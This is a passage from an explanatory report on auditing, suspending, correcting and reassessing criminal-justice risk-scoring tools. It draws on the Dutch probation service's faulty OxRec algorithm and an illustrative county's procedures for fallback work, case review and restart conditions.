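Internal auditors can check a tool every month and usually see every file, but they report to managers who may have chosen the tool. Their responsibility for checking it also needs to be clear. In the Dutch probation service, knowledge about algorithms was scattered across three organisations, and no single person or body was in charge of the algorithms. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says an earlier check of the software led to several corrections, but the service repaired the swapped formulas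 only after the inspectors found them.

The outside inspection changed much more. Besides the correction and the pause, it led the service to commission the privacy assessment that the law already required and to start a programme to manage its algorithms properly. The inspectors succeeded partly because they could read the code and its version history, which a vendor might have withheld. But they came seven years late, and regular audits would shorten that gap. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) already reviews the justice ministry, and its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* for 2025 has a section on a police algorithm called iTrechter.

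A standing ethics or community committee is better suited to questions of value, such as whether a person's neighbourhood should count against them. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could act as a substitute for ethnicity. The probation service replied that the score changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* argues that this small effect weakens the case for using the score. Dutch human rights guidance allows such a factor only if, among other strict conditions, it substantially improves the tool, and a factor with so little effect probably doesn't.

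The service took no steps to measure or prevent discrimination in the five years after the warning. However, concerns of this kind were among the reasons the inspectors chose to look at OxRec, and they then found that formulas had been swapped, an error unrelated to neighbourhoods. Van Dijck's criticism therefore had an effect only once it reached a body with the power to examine the files.

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends a community advisory committee for substantial-risk tools, with "genuine authority to raise concerns and recommend changes". It suggests considering pay for members and wants the agency to report back on what it did. Such a committee can still only recommend. Detroit's police oversight board has more power, because the city will need its approval to weaken the face recognition rules even after the court settlement expires. There is much less evidence for committees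 as a way to improve tools than for the Dutch inspection, and committees should not be expected to spot a wrong number in the code.

The county uses all three. Its technical monitor runs the monthly checks, and an outside expert, shared with two neighbouring counties, tests the tool each year. A committee that includes defence lawyers, crime victims and people who have been through pretrial release sees the figures every quarter. The director must answer the committee's recommendations in writing within 30 days and publish the answers.

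### Stop the tool and keep working

The system owner can suspend the score the same day, but will hesitate if nobody knows how the office would work without it. The county therefore writes a fallback plan in advance. While the score is off, all 400 people still get text reminders, and officers use their interviews to choose which 120 people to phone. The judge sets conditions using the facts of the case and the lawyers' arguments. Staff work without the score for one day every three months, to practise the plan and check that they can still do it.

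The Dutch service has a similar fallback. During the pause, officers rely on their structured assessment, and a second officer or a colleague checks the advice. The service agreed the change with prosecutors, the courts and the prison service, which receive that advice.

The county doesn't always have to stop using the system entirely. If an update caused the fault, the county can go back to the previous version, provided that version passed its tests. If the fault affects only people with rescheduled hearings, the county can withhold their scores until somebody fixes the fault. Neither option would have helped with OxRec, because no correct version had ever been in use and the faults affected every estimate.

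On the day it suspends the score, the county tells its staff, the judge, prosecutors and defence lawyers that it has done so and why. It also tells the vendor and any other county that uses the software. The notice should state what the county doesn't yet know, such as how many people were affected, because this is more useful to a defence lawyer than hearing nothing until the inquiry ends.

### Reopen decisions that used a faulty score

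Switching off the tool protects people who haven't been scored yet, but it doesn't correct earlier scores. Suppose the update that counted rescheduled hearings as missed ran for three months before anyone noticed, and the county scored 1,200 people in that time. The county checks all 1,200 scores against the original court records and finds that 36 people (3%) were given too many points. The extra points moved 12 of them into the "high" group, and four of those 12 are still under conditions that a judge set after seeing the score.

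Those four cases go back to the judge by the next working day. The other eight people get a letter and a corrected record, and their lawyers can ask for any further remedy. The remaining 24 had the right label but the wrong number of points, so the county corrects their records before the error can affect a later score. The county can do this only because it keeps the answers, software version and result for every score. It should keep them for as long as the decision can affect the person. EU law sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which would cover only a small part of the OxRec period.

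The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told Parliament that nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice without the faults, because their judgement can't be reconstructed. That is true of the advice, but the service might still be able to recalculate the ratings. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* notes that the service could have retrained OxRec on data it had collected since 2018, which suggests that many of the answers still exist. The inspectors also found 97 published court judgments that referred to OxRec's estimates.

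Recalculating the ratings would identify people who should have been rated lower and are still in prison or under supervision. Their lawyers could then ask for a review without anyone having to work out what an officer was thinking years ago. Neither the ministry's letter nor the answers in Struijs and Van Bruggen mention doing this.

Ratings that were too low are harder to deal with. The same member of Parliament asked how many serious violent offenders had been released early because of the faults. Recalculation could identify released people whose rating had been too low, but it couldn't show that the rating caused their release. An agency also shouldn't impose stricter conditions on someone who has done nothing wrong since release just because its own software was wrong. The county corrects such scores for future use. If the error suggests a serious and current danger, the prosecutor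 can ask for a hearing, where the judge considers the facts as well as the new score.

### Decide what would justify a restart

The Dutch service intends to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements, because it believes the tool makes advice more consistent and efficient. Before then, it will verify the whole software implementation and investigate whether using neighbourhood and income as factors is discriminatory. The ministry promised Parliament an update in autumn 2026.

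If the Dutch service repaired only OxRec's code before restarting it, the tool's predictions would still be fairly weak. Its weights are based on data from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, and the Dutch service defines 11 of the 13 facts it uses differently. For example, the developers counted someone as employed only if they had paid work, while the Dutch version includes volunteers and people who look after their children. OxRec rated a person who reoffended as riskier than one who didn't about 75% of the time in Sweden, but only 68% of the time in the Dutch validation.

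The county won't restart its score until it has met these conditions:

- The technical monitor can explain the fault and why the existing checks missed it.
- Someone who didn't write the repair has calculated 50 scores by hand and got the same results as the software.
- Recent local outcomes match the figure on the judge's screen.
- The county has reviewed every open case that the fault affected.
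- The director and the presiding judge have signed a public decision to restart.

The suspension also provides evidence about whether the score helps. If missed hearings don't rise while officers choose whom to phone, the county has less reason to bring the score back. This before-and-after comparison is rough, and with 1,200 people in each period, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to three percentage points. Even so, if suspending the score makes no visible difference, the county should require evidence that it helps before restoring it.

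If the county retires the score, the county has to remove it from forms, training materials and any local rule that mentions it. The county must also find out which other tools use the score. For example, California's system for parole violations would lose one of its inputs if the state retired the CSRA.

### Assess the tools that nobody assessed at the start

Agencies began using many tools before they had a procedure for assessing them. The Council on Criminal Justice advises agencies to assess these tools in order of urgency. The first group consists of tools that influence detention, sentencing or release, that monitor people, or that have led to complaints, errors or legal challenges. The second consists of tools that handle sensitive data, may work differently for different groups of people, have had major updates or are close to contract renewal. Administrative tools with little effect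 on individuals can wait for the regular schedule.

An agency shouldn't rely on complaints to set this order, since OxRec's users and the people it rated couldn't see its faults. It also shouldn't limit the exercise to software it considers AI. The Dutch service argued that OxRec wasn't AI because it didn't keep learning from new data. The inspectorate disagreed, but accepted that three other risk tools fall outside the definition because people wrote their scoring rules. The service uses those tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, examines where the line between traditional statistics and AI lies, but an agency can decide what to test without settling that question.

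Legal deadlines are a poor guide too. The inspectorate considers OxRec high-risk under the EU AI Act but notes that most of the Act's requirements won't apply to it until August 2030, because the tool was already in use.

The agency puts each tool through the same assessment as a new one and asks whether it would approve the tool today. The framework describes four possible results.

| Result | What the agency does |
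|---|---|
| The tool passes with its current safeguards | Records the findings and keeps monitoring |
| It passes but needs more safeguards | Sets a timetable for adding them and seeks changes to the contract |
| The agency would generally avoid it today | Moves to an alternative if there is one. Otherwise adds maximum safeguards and renews only after senior leaders review it |
| Its use is prohibited | Stops using it and plans how to do the work without it |

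The third result makes it easy for an agency to delay. The agency can conclude that no alternative exists and keep a tool it would reject if a vendor offered it now. Working without the tool should therefore count as an alternative, as it did before the agency bought the tool.

The Dutch tools for sexual offences show how hard it can be to decide whether to pause a system. The inspectors found no faults in the tools' scoring, and staff can see how many points each answer adds. But two of the three, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, have no documented validation in a Dutch population. The ministry decided that the inspectors' conclusions did not require a pause and included these tools in the improvement programme. That is defensible for a short time, since a missing test isn't proof of a fault, but it becomes harder to defend each year the service keeps using the scores without testing them.

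The county finds one tool of this kind, the software that sends alerts from ankle tags. It bought the software in 2019, and nobody has measured how many alerts are false. Because the tool monitors people and an alert can lead to an arrest, the county assesses it first. Until it has the results, an officer must phone the person and check the location data before asking for a warrant. The county also decides that the system owner will switch off the alerts if the assessment is not complete in six months.
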